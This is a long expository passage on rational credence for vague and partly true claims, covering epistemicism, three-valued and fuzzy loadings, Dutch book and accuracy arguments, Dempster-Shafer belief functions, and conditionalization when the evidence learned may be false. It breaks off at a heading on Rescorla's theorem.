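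Even for the store, Ngo asks what would determine how much error is permitted. An error of 1 metre is clearly acceptable and one of 10 kilometres clearly isn't, but he sees no reason to think that all the facts about the speaker's brain would determine an exact threshold. Wentworth's restatement avoids this problem by dropping the question of whether the original sentence was true. That works for someone planning a walk, but it is less useful to someone who has to judge whether a hotel's advertisement, "500 metres from the beach", is false.

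### Meaning as a hidden variable

Ngo also imagines a friend who says "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". The friend has not considered futures in which genetic engineering has turned people into a different species, everyone has copied their mind into a computer, or everyone lies frozen until someone can revive them. Ngo concludes that there is no fact about which of these futures the prediction included.

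Wentworth answers that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of the sentence as a hidden variable, a quantity in the person's model of the world that nobody observes directly. The conversation and the friend's later explanations are evidence about it. If S is the meaning, then

P(claim) = P(S = s₁)·P(claim | S = s₁) + P(S = s₂)·P(claim | S = s₂) + … , with one term for each possible meaning.

Suppose someone is certain that everyone will have moved into computers by then, and has a credence of 0.3 that "extinct" covers this. Their credence is 0.3 in the friend's prediction and 0.7 in its negation, as the axioms require. Wentworth accepts that someone who knows the complete physical state of the world may still be uncertain about S, and that nothing would ever resolve this uncertainty.

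He compares this to the temperature of an idealised gas. In the standard model, each component of each particle's velocity follows a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the temperature. Someone who knows n of these components exactly can estimate the temperature with a relative uncertainty of about √(2/n), which is 1 percent for 20,000 components. For a real quantity of gas, the uncertainty is tiny but never zero, even though the model leaves nothing else to learn.

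The mathematics is sound, because each possible world now consists of a physical state plus a meaning, but the arguments for obeying the axioms run into trouble. No bookmaker could settle a bet on S, and if there is no fact about S, a credence has no truth value to be close to. Williams's definition adds to the problem, because it identifies a claim's truth value with the credence an all-knowing agent ought to have. If that credence is 0.3, the claim is true to degree 0.3. Wentworth's proposal therefore comes close to the degrees of truth it was meant to avoid. It still combines the numbers differently from fuzzy logic, giving "extinct and not extinct" a value of 0 instead of 0.3.

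In a later review of his essay, Ngo objected that vagueness does not follow the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.85 that the Earth is a sphere, to allow for vagueness about what counts as a sphere. Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so the probability axioms require a credence of at least 0.85 that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, even though this is plainly false.

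This example is less damaging than it seems. The distance from the Earth's centre to sea level varies by about 21 kilometres, or a third of 1 percent, so the Earth is a sphere only in a loose sense. The points on a sphere in that sense are only roughly equally far from its centre. Ngo's conclusion therefore doesn't follow if "sphere" keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

Ngo himself does not think that degrees of truth help much with single propositions, and would rather judge whole models.

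### Degrees of truth and the liar

Abram Demski used the liar paradox to argue for degrees of truth. "This sentence is false" can't consistently be either true or false, because each implies the other. Suppose instead that sentences can have values between 0 and 1, and that the value of "X is false" is 1 minus the value of X. The liar sentence's value v must then satisfy v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

One middle value is not enough, because "This sentence is either false or half true" has no consistent value among 0, 1/2 and 1. Demski's solution follows the logic of the philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, in which truth can take any value from 0 to 1. A sentence's value must also vary continuously with the value of the sentence it is about. If a sentence describes its own value through a continuous function f, its value v must satisfy v = f(v), and every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has such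 a v.

The drawback is that this language has no way to say that a sentence is absolutely true. "This sentence is less than absolutely true" would need an f that equals 1 for every v below 1 and 0 at v = 1. That function is not continuous, and no v satisfies v = f(v). The language does allow a steep continuous function, such as 9(1 − v) capped at 1, which gives the sentence the value 0.9.

This is a reason to allow degrees of truth in sentences about truth, but "Alain is bald" is not about truth. Demski connects the two kinds of sentence by following the philosopher Hartry Field, who treats truth as vague. In Demski's view, anyone who calls Jeff bald may also have to call Sid bald, and contexts differ only in how bald someone must be to count as bald.

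That picture fits baldness better than it fits the refrigerator example. To a thirsty person, a sealed bottle of lemonade is closer to water than an eggplant is, but to a chemist worried about moisture, the eggplant counts and the lemonade doesn't. Moving a threshold along a single ordering can't give both results. Demski grants that there are other kinds of context-dependence and thinks that people could model them indirectly.

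### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that vague sentences need no restating, because they already express exact propositions. On this view, as Timothy Williamson (1996) describes it in *What makes it a heap?*, a vague expression has sharp boundaries that speakers cannot locate.

The case for epistemicism starts from the heap puzzle, which Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, says any theory of vagueness must solve. A million grains of sand, suitably arranged, are a heap. If removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then after 999,999 removals the single grain left is still a heap. That is absurd, so in classical logic some removal must stop it from being a heap. Epistemicists accept this and add that nobody can know which removal it is.

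The cut-off then becomes one more unknown. If baldness depended only on the number of hairs, a person's credence that someone with 437 hairs is bald would equal their credence that the cut-off is 437 or higher. Chapman grants that this lets people keep ordinary logic and probability, but he calls the view silly because he thinks nobody can seriously believe that one hair makes a qualitative difference. Rival theories that put a buffer zone between the true and the false have a similar difficulty, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they still need a line at the edge of the zone.

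Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, says that epistemicists must explain both why anyone should believe in the sharp cut-offs and why people cannot find them. Williamson answers the second by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. If English speakers had used "bald" slightly differently, the cut-off would have been slightly different. Someone who correctly guessed 437 hairs would probably still have guessed 437 and been wrong, so even a correct guess is luck. This may explain why nobody could know where a cut-off was, but it gives no reason to think there is one.

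Williamson also proposes that a word does not apply when people's use of it leaves open whether it does. In a future where everyone lives inside computers, the friend's prediction of extinction might therefore be false. But people's use of "survive" may also leave this case open, and by the same rule humanity would not have survived either.

If epistemicism is true, the betting and accuracy arguments still apply in full, because every vague claim has a truth value, even though nobody can use it to settle a bet or calculate a score. But epistemicism offers little practical guidance, since no examination of Alain's head could change anyone's credence about where the cut-off lies.

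### When the choice of restatement matters

People who need to settle a bet or score a forecast therefore still have to choose an exact claim. "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" might become a claim about how much water a gauge at a named weather station collects between midnight and midnight. Other restatements are just as reasonable, and a forecaster's credences in them can differ:

| Exact claim | Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation |
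|---|---|---|
| Some rain falls somewhere in the city | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The gauge collects at least 0.1 millimetres | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The gauge collects at least 1 millimetre | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Each row is coherent. But a forecaster who uses the top row's meaning of "it will rain" and the bottom row's meaning of "it won't rain" has a credence of 0.65 in each, a total of 1.30, although each number is right for the exact claim behind it. (Chapman's refrigerator example gives a total of nearly 2 in a similar way.) Restating keeps credences coherent only if the person uses the same restatement for a claim, its negation and everything they infer from it. The exact claim also may not be the one that matters, since the gauge can stay dry while someone across the city gets soaked.

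The choice of restatement matters much less when all the reasonable ones have nearly the same probability. In *How “HIV is the cause of AIDS” is true*, Chapman (2026) considers that claim almost perfectly certain, even though he thinks it is true only relative to particular situations and purposes. The name "HIV" covers twelve groups of viruses, which descend from different viruses of chimpanzees, gorillas and monkeys, and Chapman argues that a virus has to cause AIDS to count as HIV. The official US definition of AIDS requires HIV infection plus either one of 27 other diseases or a severe shortage of certain immune cells. Replacing each term with its definition leaves only the claim that various unrelated viruses cause various unrelated diseases.

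A virologist could avoid the circularity by listing the twelve groups by ancestry. The claim that these viruses destroy immune cells, usually making untreated patients ill, would then be factual. A different list of diseases or cell-count threshold would hardly change its probability, so people can be nearly certain of it before anyone chooses a definition of AIDS. The phrase "the cause" still needs some care, because Chapman says that other things are the cause of AIDS for some important purposes.

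In Chapman's own restatement, a certain set of treatments can usually prevent or treat a variety of unrelated diseases, and usually works against any of a particular set of viruses. This is more useful to a doctor than the circular version, but it is still inexact because both claims rely on "usually".

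## What does coherence require when truth has more than two values?

We can accept that "Patchy is red" may be neither simply true nor simply false, instead of replacing it with an exact claim about wavelengths. Its probability is then no longer an average of zeros and ones, because Patchy is a borderline case in some worlds. Logicians and philosophers have worked out what coherence requires when the sentence has a numerical truth value in those worlds too. Much of ordinary probability theory still holds, but which credences are coherent depends on that value.

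### Three statuses and their numbers

The simplest theory adds one status, in-between, to truth and falsity. The American logician Stephen Kleene gave rules for combining the three, usually called the strong Kleene tables. True ranks highest, then in-between, then false. A conjunction has the lower status of its two parts, and a disjunction has the higher. Negation swaps true and false but leaves in-between alone:

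| Patchy is red | Patchy is not red | Red or not red | Red and not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | False |
| In-between | In-between | In-between | In-between |
| False | True | True | False |

The tables contain no numbers. Williams proposes giving each status the credence an all-knowing agent would have in a claim with that status. Truth still gets 1 and falsity 0, but there are three natural candidates for the status in between. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the agent might reject them as firmly as false ones, which gives 0 (the gap loading). If they are both true and false, the agent might accept them fully, which gives 1 (the glut loading). If they are half true, the number is 1/2 (the half-true loading).

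Each loading has its own logic. Williams counts B as a consequence of A if B's truth value is at least as high as A's in every world. Under the gap loading, "Patchy is red or not red" is not a logical truth, because it has the value 0 if Patchy is borderline. Under the glut loading, it always has the value 1, but "Patchy is red and not red" can also have the value 1, so a contradiction does not imply every sentence. This is the logic of paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest defends for sentences like the liar ("This sentence is false"). Under the half-true loading, "Patchy is red or not red" is not a logical truth, and "Patchy is red and not red" does not imply every sentence.

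### Expected truth values

A credence in the generalised theory is still an average of truth values, weighted by how likely each world is. Suppose someone has seen Patchy only in poor light. They have a credence of 0.6 that it is clearly red, 0.3 that it is borderline and 0.1 that it is clearly not red. Under the half-true loading, their credence in "Patchy is red" should be

0.6·1 + 0.3·½ + 0.1·0 = 0.75.

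The same calculation gives the other credences:

| Loading | Red | Not red | Red or not red | Red and not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (in-between = 0) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Glut (in-between = 1) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Half-true (in-between = ½) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The person's opinion about Patchy's colour is the same in every row. Under the gap loading, the credences in "red" and "not red" add up to only 0.7, because the 0.3 for borderline worlds counts towards neither. Under the glut loading, the 0.3 counts towards both, so they add up to 1.3. Under the half-true loading, they add up to 1, as in the standard theory, and only the credences in compound sentences differ from that theory.

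### Sure losses and needless error

The betting and accuracy arguments both extend to these credences. Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof of the Dutch book theorem that also covers several nonclassical logics. If a bet on A pays the truth value of A, a person is safe from Dutch books exactly when their credences are expected truth values. Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, extended Joyce's accuracy argument to nonclassical logics, using Joyce's assumptions about inaccuracy. If someone's credences are not weighted averages of truth values, some other set of credences is closer to the truth values in every world.

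The proofs work because the classical geometry does not depend on where the corners are. Each world is again a point whose coordinates are the truth values of "red" and "not red". Under the gap loading, the points (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) form a triangle that contains every pair of credences adding up to 1 or less. Under the glut loading, the borderline point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the triangle contains the pairs that add up to 1 or more. Under the half-true loading, the borderline point is (½, ½), which lies on the line between the other two, so the credences must add up to exactly 1.

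Credences of 0.6 in "red" and 0.1 in "not red" are therefore coherent under the gap loading but not under the half-true one. If bets on borderline claims pay half, someone with these credences will sell a bet on each claim for a total of 0.70, then pay out 1, either all on one bet or 0.50 on each, and lose 0.30. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 and 0.25. Moving to them lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.125 if Patchy is clearly red or borderline, and from 1.17 to 1.125 if it is clearly not red.

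These theorems establish only which credences fit a given set of truth values. Someone who holds credences of 0.6 and 0.1 because they think borderline claims deserve no credence can accept every step of the proofs without changing either number.

In *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, Molinari (2023) follows an argument by the statistician Dennis Lindley to reach a weaker conclusion from weaker assumptions about inaccuracy. Suppose the penalty is the cube of the distance from the truth value. Someone who thinks three alternatives equally likely then minimises their expected penalty with a credence of about 0.41 in each. These credences total 1.24, which breaks the probability axioms, but a fixed formula converts each 0.41 back into 1/3. Lindley showed that any credences that are not accuracy-dominated can be converted into probabilities in this way.

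Molinari extends this to logics in which every truth value is 0 or 1, which covers the gap and glut loadings but not the half-true loading. Lindley's proof depends on whether small changes to the credences in A and not-A can lower the penalty in every world. It fails under the glut loading because there are three kinds of world and only two credences to adjust. Molinari instead adjusts the credences in A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". These have at most four combinations of truth values, so there are again enough credences to adjust.

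### The generalised axioms

Paris also gave axioms for these credences:

1. Logical truths have probability 1, and claims that imply everything have probability 0.
2. If B is a consequence of A, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
3. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

"Logical truth" and "consequence" now refer to the logic that goes with the loading. The third axiom replaces the usual addition rule. It holds for the strong Kleene tables because, in each world, "A or B" has the higher of the values of A and B, and "A and B" has the lower, so both sides have the same total. Averaging over worlds keeps the totals equal. In the example, the sums for "red or not red" and "red and not red" are 0.7 + 0 under the gap loading, 1 + 0.3 under the glut loading and 0.85 + 0.15 under the half-true loading, which match the sums for "red" and "not red".

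A set of axioms is complete if every set of credences that obeys the axioms is a set of expected truth values. Paris's axioms are complete, for a finite language, if three conditions hold. Every truth value must be 0 or 1. A conjunction must have the value 1 exactly when both its parts do, and a disjunction the value 0 exactly when both its parts do. Consequence must follow Williams's rule that the truth value never drops from premises to conclusion. Classical logic meets these conditions, as do the gap and glut loadings and suitable versions of intuitionistic logic. Adding words such as "necessarily" or "always" to the language usually leaves the axioms complete.

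The half-true loading fails the first condition, and the axioms are then too weak. Credences of 0.6 in "red", 0.1 in "not red", 0.6 in "red or not red" and 0.1 in "red and not red" obey all three, yet they lead to the sure loss of 0.30. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wronski (2022), in *Probability and symmetric logic*, solved this case, which Paris and Williams had left open. Their solution keeps the second and third axioms and adds two more:

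- P(not-A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) − P(A and not-A and B and not-B)

In classical logic the last term of the second rule is always 0, and the rule just splits A into the cases with B and without it. With more than two truth values, the last term prevents double counting. If A is true and B is half true, then "A and B" and "A and not-B" are each half true, and their values add up to 1, the value of A. If A is also half true, the two values still add up to 1, which is 1/2 more than the value of A. The last term is then 1/2, which removes the excess.

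Williams also proposes a rule stated without connectives. If two lists of sentences have the same total truth value in every world, they must have the same total credence. Expected truth values always satisfy this rule, and the ordinary addition rule and Paris's third axiom are special cases. But it isn't clear how much the rule adds in a particular logic, since that depends on which sentences the language contains.

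Bradley argued that intermediate truth values make no difference to which credences are coherent, but this conclusion holds only if contradictions always have the value 0. He reasoned that if claims can also be plainly true or false, an intermediate value is just an average of zeros and ones. Gil Sanchez and colleagues point out that this fails under the half-true loading. When Patchy is borderline, "red and not red" has the value 1/2. When Patchy is clearly red or clearly not red, the same sentence has the value 0, so averaging its values in the clear cases gives 0, not 1/2.

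### Do the probabilities add up to 2?

In Meaningness, David Chapman argues that probability theory cannot handle claims that are only partly true. His example is the claim "there is water in the refrigerator" when the refrigerator holds only an eggplant. The claim is almost certainly sort of true and almost certainly sort of false. The probabilities of truth and falsity have to add up to 1, but these add up to nearly 2, so Chapman concludes that "the math doesn't work for sort-of truths."

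The argument has a gap even in the standard theory. The axioms limit the total credence in a claim and its negation, but "it is sort of true" and "it is sort of false" may not negate each other. The negation of "it is sort of true that there is water" is "it is not even sort of true that there is water", so someone with a credence of 0.99 in the first should have 0.01 in the second. They can also have a credence of 0.99 that it is sort of false, just as they can be nearly certain both that a glass is partly full and that it is partly empty.

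Chapman could reply that he means the plain claim that there is water and the plain claim that there is not. The standard theory does forbid a credence of 0.99 in both, but the generalised theory allows it under one loading. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.98 that the water claim is in-between, 0.01 that it is true and 0.01 that it is false:

| Loading | There is water | There is no water | Total |
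|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Glut | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Half-true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Under the glut loading, where bets on in-between claims pay in full, credences in "there is water" and "there is no water" can coherently total 1.98. This total equals the credence in "there is water or there is no water", which is 1, plus the credence in "there is water and there is no water", which is 0.98. Nobody can make a Dutch book against these credences, and no other credences are more accurate in every world. So the mathematics works for sort-of truths, but not with the classical axioms.

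The drawback is that people can infer less. Suppose the person is also nearly certain that either there is no water in the refrigerator or there is something to drink. In classical probability, a credence of 0.99 in this and 0.99 in "there is water" would require a credence of at least 0.98 in "there is something to drink". Under the glut loading there is no such minimum, because the eggplant makes both premises acceptable even though there is nothing to drink.

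This supports a different complaint of Chapman's, that a truth value of "sort of" is formally possible but not much use. He writes that if a claim is sort of true and sort of false, people want to know in what sense it is true and in what sense it is false. None of the three loadings includes that information. With a number for the in-between value, the thirsty person can work out how much credence to have in "there is water", but they would learn more from hearing that the water is inside an eggplant.

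### When a disjunction is true but neither half is

When Patchy is borderline, the strong Kleene tables make "Patchy is red or not red" in-between, but supervaluationists think it is true. In their view, the way people use "red" leaves several acceptable places to draw the boundary between red and orange. They count a claim as true if it is true with every acceptable boundary. If Patchy is borderline, neither "Patchy is red" nor "Patchy is not red" is true with every boundary, but "Patchy is red or not red" is.

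Williams gives a claim that passes the test the value 1 and every other claim the value 0. The credences for Patchy are then 0.6 in "red", 0.1 in "not red", 1 in their disjunction and 0 in their conjunction. These break Paris's third axiom, since 0.6 + 0.1 is not 1 + 0. An inequality takes its place:

P(A or B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

with similar inequalities for longer disjunctions. For three claims, the right-hand side adds the three single credences, subtracts the credences in the three pairs, and adds back the credence in all three together.

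Paris, using work by Glenn Shafer and Jean-Yves Jaffray, showed that the credences that obey these inequalities are exactly the Dempster-Shafer belief functions. Shafer and the statistician Arthur Dempster had developed these functions for evidence that supports a group of possibilities without supporting any one of them. In Patchy's case, a weight of 0.6 goes to "red", 0.1 to "not red", and 0.3 to the pair, undivided. Belief in a claim is the total weight on the possibilities, or groups of possibilities, that guarantee it.

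The two theories use the same mathematics but interpret it differently. A detective whose evidence points to one of two brothers may later learn which of them did it, and the undivided weight will then move to that brother. If Patchy is borderline, the 0.3 can't move to either "red" or "not red" in this way. Williams notes that some people conclude from supervaluationism that the credence in "red" should be imprecise instead of low. In this example, it might cover the range from 0.6 to 0.9.

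The philosopher Hartry Field has explored the low-credence approach, and in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) he applies indeterminacy to more than ordinary vagueness. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, so it may be indeterminate which of the two their phrase "heavier than" was about. A historian who thinks nothing settles this could be nearly certain that it was about one or the other and still have very little credence in either. The half-true loading is harder to motivate here, since the old phrase does not lie halfway along a scale from mass to weight.

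### Continuous degrees of truth

Many claims seem to need more than one status between truth and falsity. For example, a patch of color may be a little closer to red than to orange. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, proposed in 1968 that the probability of a fuzzy event is the average degree to which it occurs. Milne (2009) defends this definition with a Dutch book argument in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*.

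Milne's bets pay in proportion to how true a proposition is. Someone who buys a bet on A with stake S at the price p·S gains (v(A) − p)·S, where v(A) is A's degree of truth, from 0 to 1. If A is true to degree x, this gain equals x times the gain when A is fully true plus (1 − x) times the gain when A is fully false. A bet that loses in both of those cases therefore loses at every degree of truth, and Milne can take the rest of the proof from the classical case. The same method gives P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) for any logic in which the truth values obey that equation.

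In one such logic, Jan Łukasiewicz's, the value of a disjunction is the sum of the values of its two parts, with a maximum of 1. The value of a conjunction is that sum minus 1, with a minimum of 0. If Patchy is half red, "red or not red" has the value 1 and "red and not red" has the value 0. With the same opinions about Patchy as before, the credences become 0.75 in "red", 0.25 in "not red", 1 in "red or not red" and 0 in "red and not red". Someone who follows classical logic and has a credence of 0.75 in "red" would have the same four credences. But "Patchy is red and Patchy is red" has the value 0 when Patchy is half red, so it gets a credence of only 0.6, although it only repeats "Patchy is red", which gets 0.75.

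Paris found that familiar-looking axioms are complete for Łukasiewicz's logic with any finite number of truth values. According to Williams, the logician Daniele Mundici later extended this result to all truth values from 0 to 1. The rules for coherence are therefore no more complicated with infinitely many degrees of truth than with two.

Milne also shows how closely the generalised theory depends on the classical one. With n + 1 equally spaced truth values,

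P(A) = (0/n)·P(A has value 0/n) + (1/n)·P(A has value 1/n) + … + (n/n)·P(A has value n/n).

Each claim about A's truth value is itself either true or false, and the probabilities of these claims obey the ordinary axioms. So people who use the theory can keep classical probability. They apply it to claims about degrees of truth and then take an average.

This is reassuring mathematically, but it brings back part of the original assumption, because every claim must still have an exact degree of truth in each world. Someone who doubts that Patchy is either red or not red may also doubt that "Patchy is red" is true to degree 0.5 rather than 0.51. In later work, Field rejects any definite distribution of truth values, even nonclassical ones. On that view, the arguments from averages over worlds have no definite truth values to average.

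### Learning something that may be partly true

Classical conditionalization amounts to multiplying the credence in each world by the truth value of the evidence there, then dividing by the total. Williams keeps this rule when truth values lie between 0 and 1. If the person learns that Patchy is red, the result depends on the loading:

| Loading | Clearly red | Borderline | Clearly not red | Credence in "red" | Credence in "not red" |
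|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Glut | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Half-true | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Under the half-true loading, someone who learns that Patchy is red ends up with a credence of only 0.9 that it is. Someone already certain that Patchy is borderline would stay at 0.5. For that person, "Patchy is red" would be probabilistically independent of itself by the usual definition. Williams finds this surprising and thinks people need to be careful about using such conditional probabilities to measure how well evidence supports a hypothesis.

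Learning the same thing again also changes the credences, which never happens with classical conditionalization. A second multiplication raises the credence in "red" from 0.9 to about 0.94. This would make sense if the evidence came from independent witnesses who always call a clearly red patch red, call a borderline one red half the time, and never call any other patch red. Ordinary conditionalization on one witness's report would give exactly the credences 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and a second witness's report would be further evidence. But if the same witness repeats the report, the person has learned nothing new and should not update again.

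The usual formula P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) no longer works in general. Under the half-true loading, it gives "red" a credence of 0.75/0.75 = 1 and "not red" a credence of 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. These add up to 1.2, which is incoherent under that loading. The formula needs a different "and", whose value is the product of the values of its parts. Bayes' theorem then keeps its usual form. A three-valued language cannot contain this connective, because repeated multiplication by 1/2 gives 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

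Milne supports the same rule with conditional bets. Classically, a bet on A given B goes ahead if B is true and is called off if B is false. Milne instead scales the bet by B's truth value, so the gain is v(B)·(v(A) − p)·S. He shows that bettors could use other kinds of "and" for conditional bets, but only the product guarantees credences that obey the axioms.

### Who chooses the number?

These theorems don't show that a borderline claim should get a credence of 1/2, or any number at all. Tim Maudlin, who uses strong Kleene logic to treat the liar paradox, denies that the middle status gives any guidance about what to believe. Field treats the three statuses as only a device for working out which arguments are valid, so he considers it a mistake to ask how much credence an all-knowing agent would have in a claim with the middle status.

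The glut loading is questionable even for people who think that some claims are both true and false. Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that an all-knowing agent should have a credence of 1 in such a claim, as if it were only true. They suggest that the agent might be certain both that the claim is true and that it is false, which a single number cannot represent.

Bets raise the problem in a practical form, since someone has to decide what to pay when Patchy turns out to be borderline. The person who thinks Patchy 0.6 likely to be clearly red and 0.3 likely to be borderline would have a different fair price under each rule:

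| Rule for a borderline patch | Fair price of a bet that Patchy is red |
|---|---|
| Pays nothing | 0.60 |
| Pays half | 0.75 |
| Pays in full | 0.90 |
| Bet is off and the money goes back | 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86 |

The first three prices match the three loadings. The refund does not correspond to any fixed payment, because it depends on the price the bettor paid.

The betting and accuracy arguments conflict if a bet on a borderline claim pays an amount different from the credence an all-knowing agent would have in that claim. Suppose the agent's credence would be 0.5 but the bet pays nothing. Someone certain that Patchy is borderline should then have a credence of 0.5 to be accurate, but would be sure to lose money if they bought the bet for 0.50. Williams points out that the conflict disappears if the two numbers match, but leaves open whether they must match and, if so, why. A bookmaker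 and customers can agree on a payment, but it is much less clear that their agreement could settle what someone ought to believe.

Milne considers bets whose payoff is some other increasing function of a claim's degree of truth, such as its square. A half-true claim would then pay 1/4, and someone could coherently have a credence below 0.5 in a claim that is certain to be more than half true. Milne regards such credences as distorted. That is fair if the number 1/2 captures what "half true" already means, but someone who doubts this will see the degree of truth and its square as just two ways to number the same ranking of claims from less to more true.

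Gil Sanchez and colleagues find a further gap in the betting argument. The usual reason for treating a credence as a fair price is that a bet at that price has an expected gain of zero. With three possible payments, the credence in A alone does not determine the expected gain. If someone's credence in A is 1/3, it is not obvious why they should sell a bet for 4 when it pays 12 if A is true and 6 if A is half true.

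Their remedy is to replace the single credence with one for each status. For Patchy these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the fair price is 0.6 + ½·0.3 = 0.75 when borderline claims pay half. The argument then works, because the price follows from the person's own expectations. They also consider simpler bets that pay only if a claim has a particular status, which can reveal mistakes that the other bets don't. Someone might have a credence of 3/4 that A is true but only 1/2 that "A or not-A" is true, even though "A or not-A" is true whenever A is. If they think A is otherwise false and "A or not-A" is otherwise half true, bets on both claims are worth 0.75 when half-true claims pay half, so the prices don't reveal the mistake. But a bookmaker who takes bets on the statuses themselves can guarantee that the person loses money.

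### Half true and half certain

The half-true loading gives two people in different situations the same credence of 1/2 in "the swatch is red". One sees the swatch in good light and knows that the sentence is exactly half true. The other has a sealed envelope that contains a red swatch or a green one, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Philosophers disagree about whether these people have the same attitude to the sentence.

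Stephen Schiffer thinks that vagueness produces its own kind of partial belief, which follows different rules from the kind that uncertainty produces. The two kinds do seem to combine differently. If Tom is half bald and half tall, it is natural to be half confident that he is both, but it would be a mistake to be half confident that two coins in the air will both land heads.

Nicholas J. J. Smith replies that there is only one kind of degree of belief, which is always an expected degree of truth. On this account, the two examples differ only in their truth values. "Tom is bald" and "Tom is tall" each have the value 1/2 in every world, and their conjunction takes the lower of the two values, so it averages 1/2. "Both coins land heads" has the value 1 in one of four equally likely worlds and 0 in the others, so it averages 1/4. Keefe (2016) argues in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*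 that Smith's account fails, and discusses the worry that degrees due to vagueness have a different structure from degrees due to uncertainty.

Even if the two credences are of one kind, they should not always lead to the same action. The person with the envelope has a reason to open it before deciding, while the person with the borderline swatch will learn nothing by looking longer. The outcomes may also differ in value. Suppose a designer would pay 100 for a red swatch, nothing for a green one, and 90 for the half-red one because it is close enough for the job. The half-red swatch is worth 90 and the envelope only 50, although the designer's credence in "the swatch is red" is 1/2 in both cases.

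Williams's version of decision theory allows for this. He adapts Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an act's value is the average value of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by how likely they are given the act. The designer can value a world with a borderline swatch at 90, or at 10 if the job needs a true red, whatever the truth value of "red" in that world. But the choice then depends on how likely each kind of world is, and the credence in "red" alone does not determine that. According to Williams, John MacFarlane argues that graphs describe people's attitudes in these cases better than single numbers do. The designer's graph would have one peak in the middle for the half-red swatch and a peak at each end for the envelope.

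A person can also be half certain about which loading is right. Suppose the person who saw Patchy in poor light is evenly divided between the gap and glut loadings. Averaging those two rows of credences gives 0.75 in "red", 0.25 in "not red", 0.85 in their disjunction and 0.15 in their conjunction. Someone who is sure that borderline claims are half true has the same credences, so we couldn't tell which view a person holds from the prices at which they would bet on these four sentences.

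The difference appears when they are told that Patchy is red. The person who is sure of the half-true loading moves to 0.9, as before. The undecided person moves to 1, because the update removes every possibility in which "Patchy is red" has the value 0, including those in which Patchy is borderline and borderline claims have the value 0.

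## What happens when the evidence learned is false?

Anyone who conditionalizes on something false rules out the actual world, as Don Foster would have done if he had misread the Wanda Tinasky letters and conditionalized on his misreading. Such mistakes are common because people misread instruments, mishear reports and believe liars.

Suppose a gardener has a credence of 0.5 that the soil in a plot is acidic (H). A test paper turns red (E) with probability 0.9 if the soil is acidic and 0.1 if it is not. An assistant reads the paper and gets the colour wrong one time in ten, whether or not it is red. The assistant says the paper is red.

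A gardener who conditionalizes on E, that the paper is red, ends up with a credence of 0.9 in H. But the gardener could conditionalize on the assistant's report instead. If the soil is acidic, the probability of hearing "red" is 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82. If it is not acidic, the probability of hearing "red" is 0.1·0.9 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.18. The two hypotheses started out equally likely, so the credence in H becomes 0.82.

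### True evidence in the standard set-up

The usual arguments for conditionalization start from a list of things the person might learn, exactly one of which must be true. The person learns which one is true and gives it a credence of 1, which Bayesians call certainty.

Evidence is factive if only true propositions can count as evidence. Rescorla (2021), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, finds that many statements of conditionalization assume factive evidence, often without discussion. Frank Ramsey, for instance, wrote of "the fact observed". Bas van Fraassen's version instead applies to any proposition that a person comes to give probability 1, even a false one.

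Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, credits Rescorla with pointing out that four leading arguments for conditionalization need the evidence to be true. They include David Lewis's betting argument and the accuracy argument of Hilary Greaves and David Wallace.

### Lewis's bets over time

Lewis devised a Dutch book in 1972 with bets at two different times. Suppose the gardener plans to move only to 0.7 on learning that the paper is red, although the old credences require 0.9. A bookmaker who knows this plan can offer three bets:

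1. Before the test, the gardener pays 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if the soil is acidic. The gardener gets the 0.90 back if the paper is not red.
2. Also before the test, the gardener takes an even bet on the colour, winning 0.10 if the paper is red and losing 0.10 if it is not.
3. If they learn that the paper is red, the gardener sells the bookmaker a bet that pays 1 if the soil is acidic, for 0.70.

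Each bet is fair by the gardener's credences when it is made. If the paper is red, the gardener has bought a bet for 0.90 and sold the same bet for 0.70, and the side bet pays back only 0.10 of the difference, leaving a loss of 0.10. If the paper is not red, only the side bet counts, and the gardener loses 0.10 on it.

This calculation assumes that the bookmaker makes the last offer exactly when the paper is red. Suppose instead that both parties trust the assistant, and that a neutral person later checks the paper and settles the bets. The gardener's gains and losses are then:

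| Actual colour | Soil | Both became certain of red | Both became certain of not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Acidic | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Red | Not acidic | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Not red | Acidic | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Not red | Not acidic | +0.60 | −0.10 |

The gardener loses 0.10 whenever the parties are right about the colour, but can profit when they are wrong. Lewis's bets therefore do not guarantee a loss if the evidence might be false.

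### Rescorla's theorem

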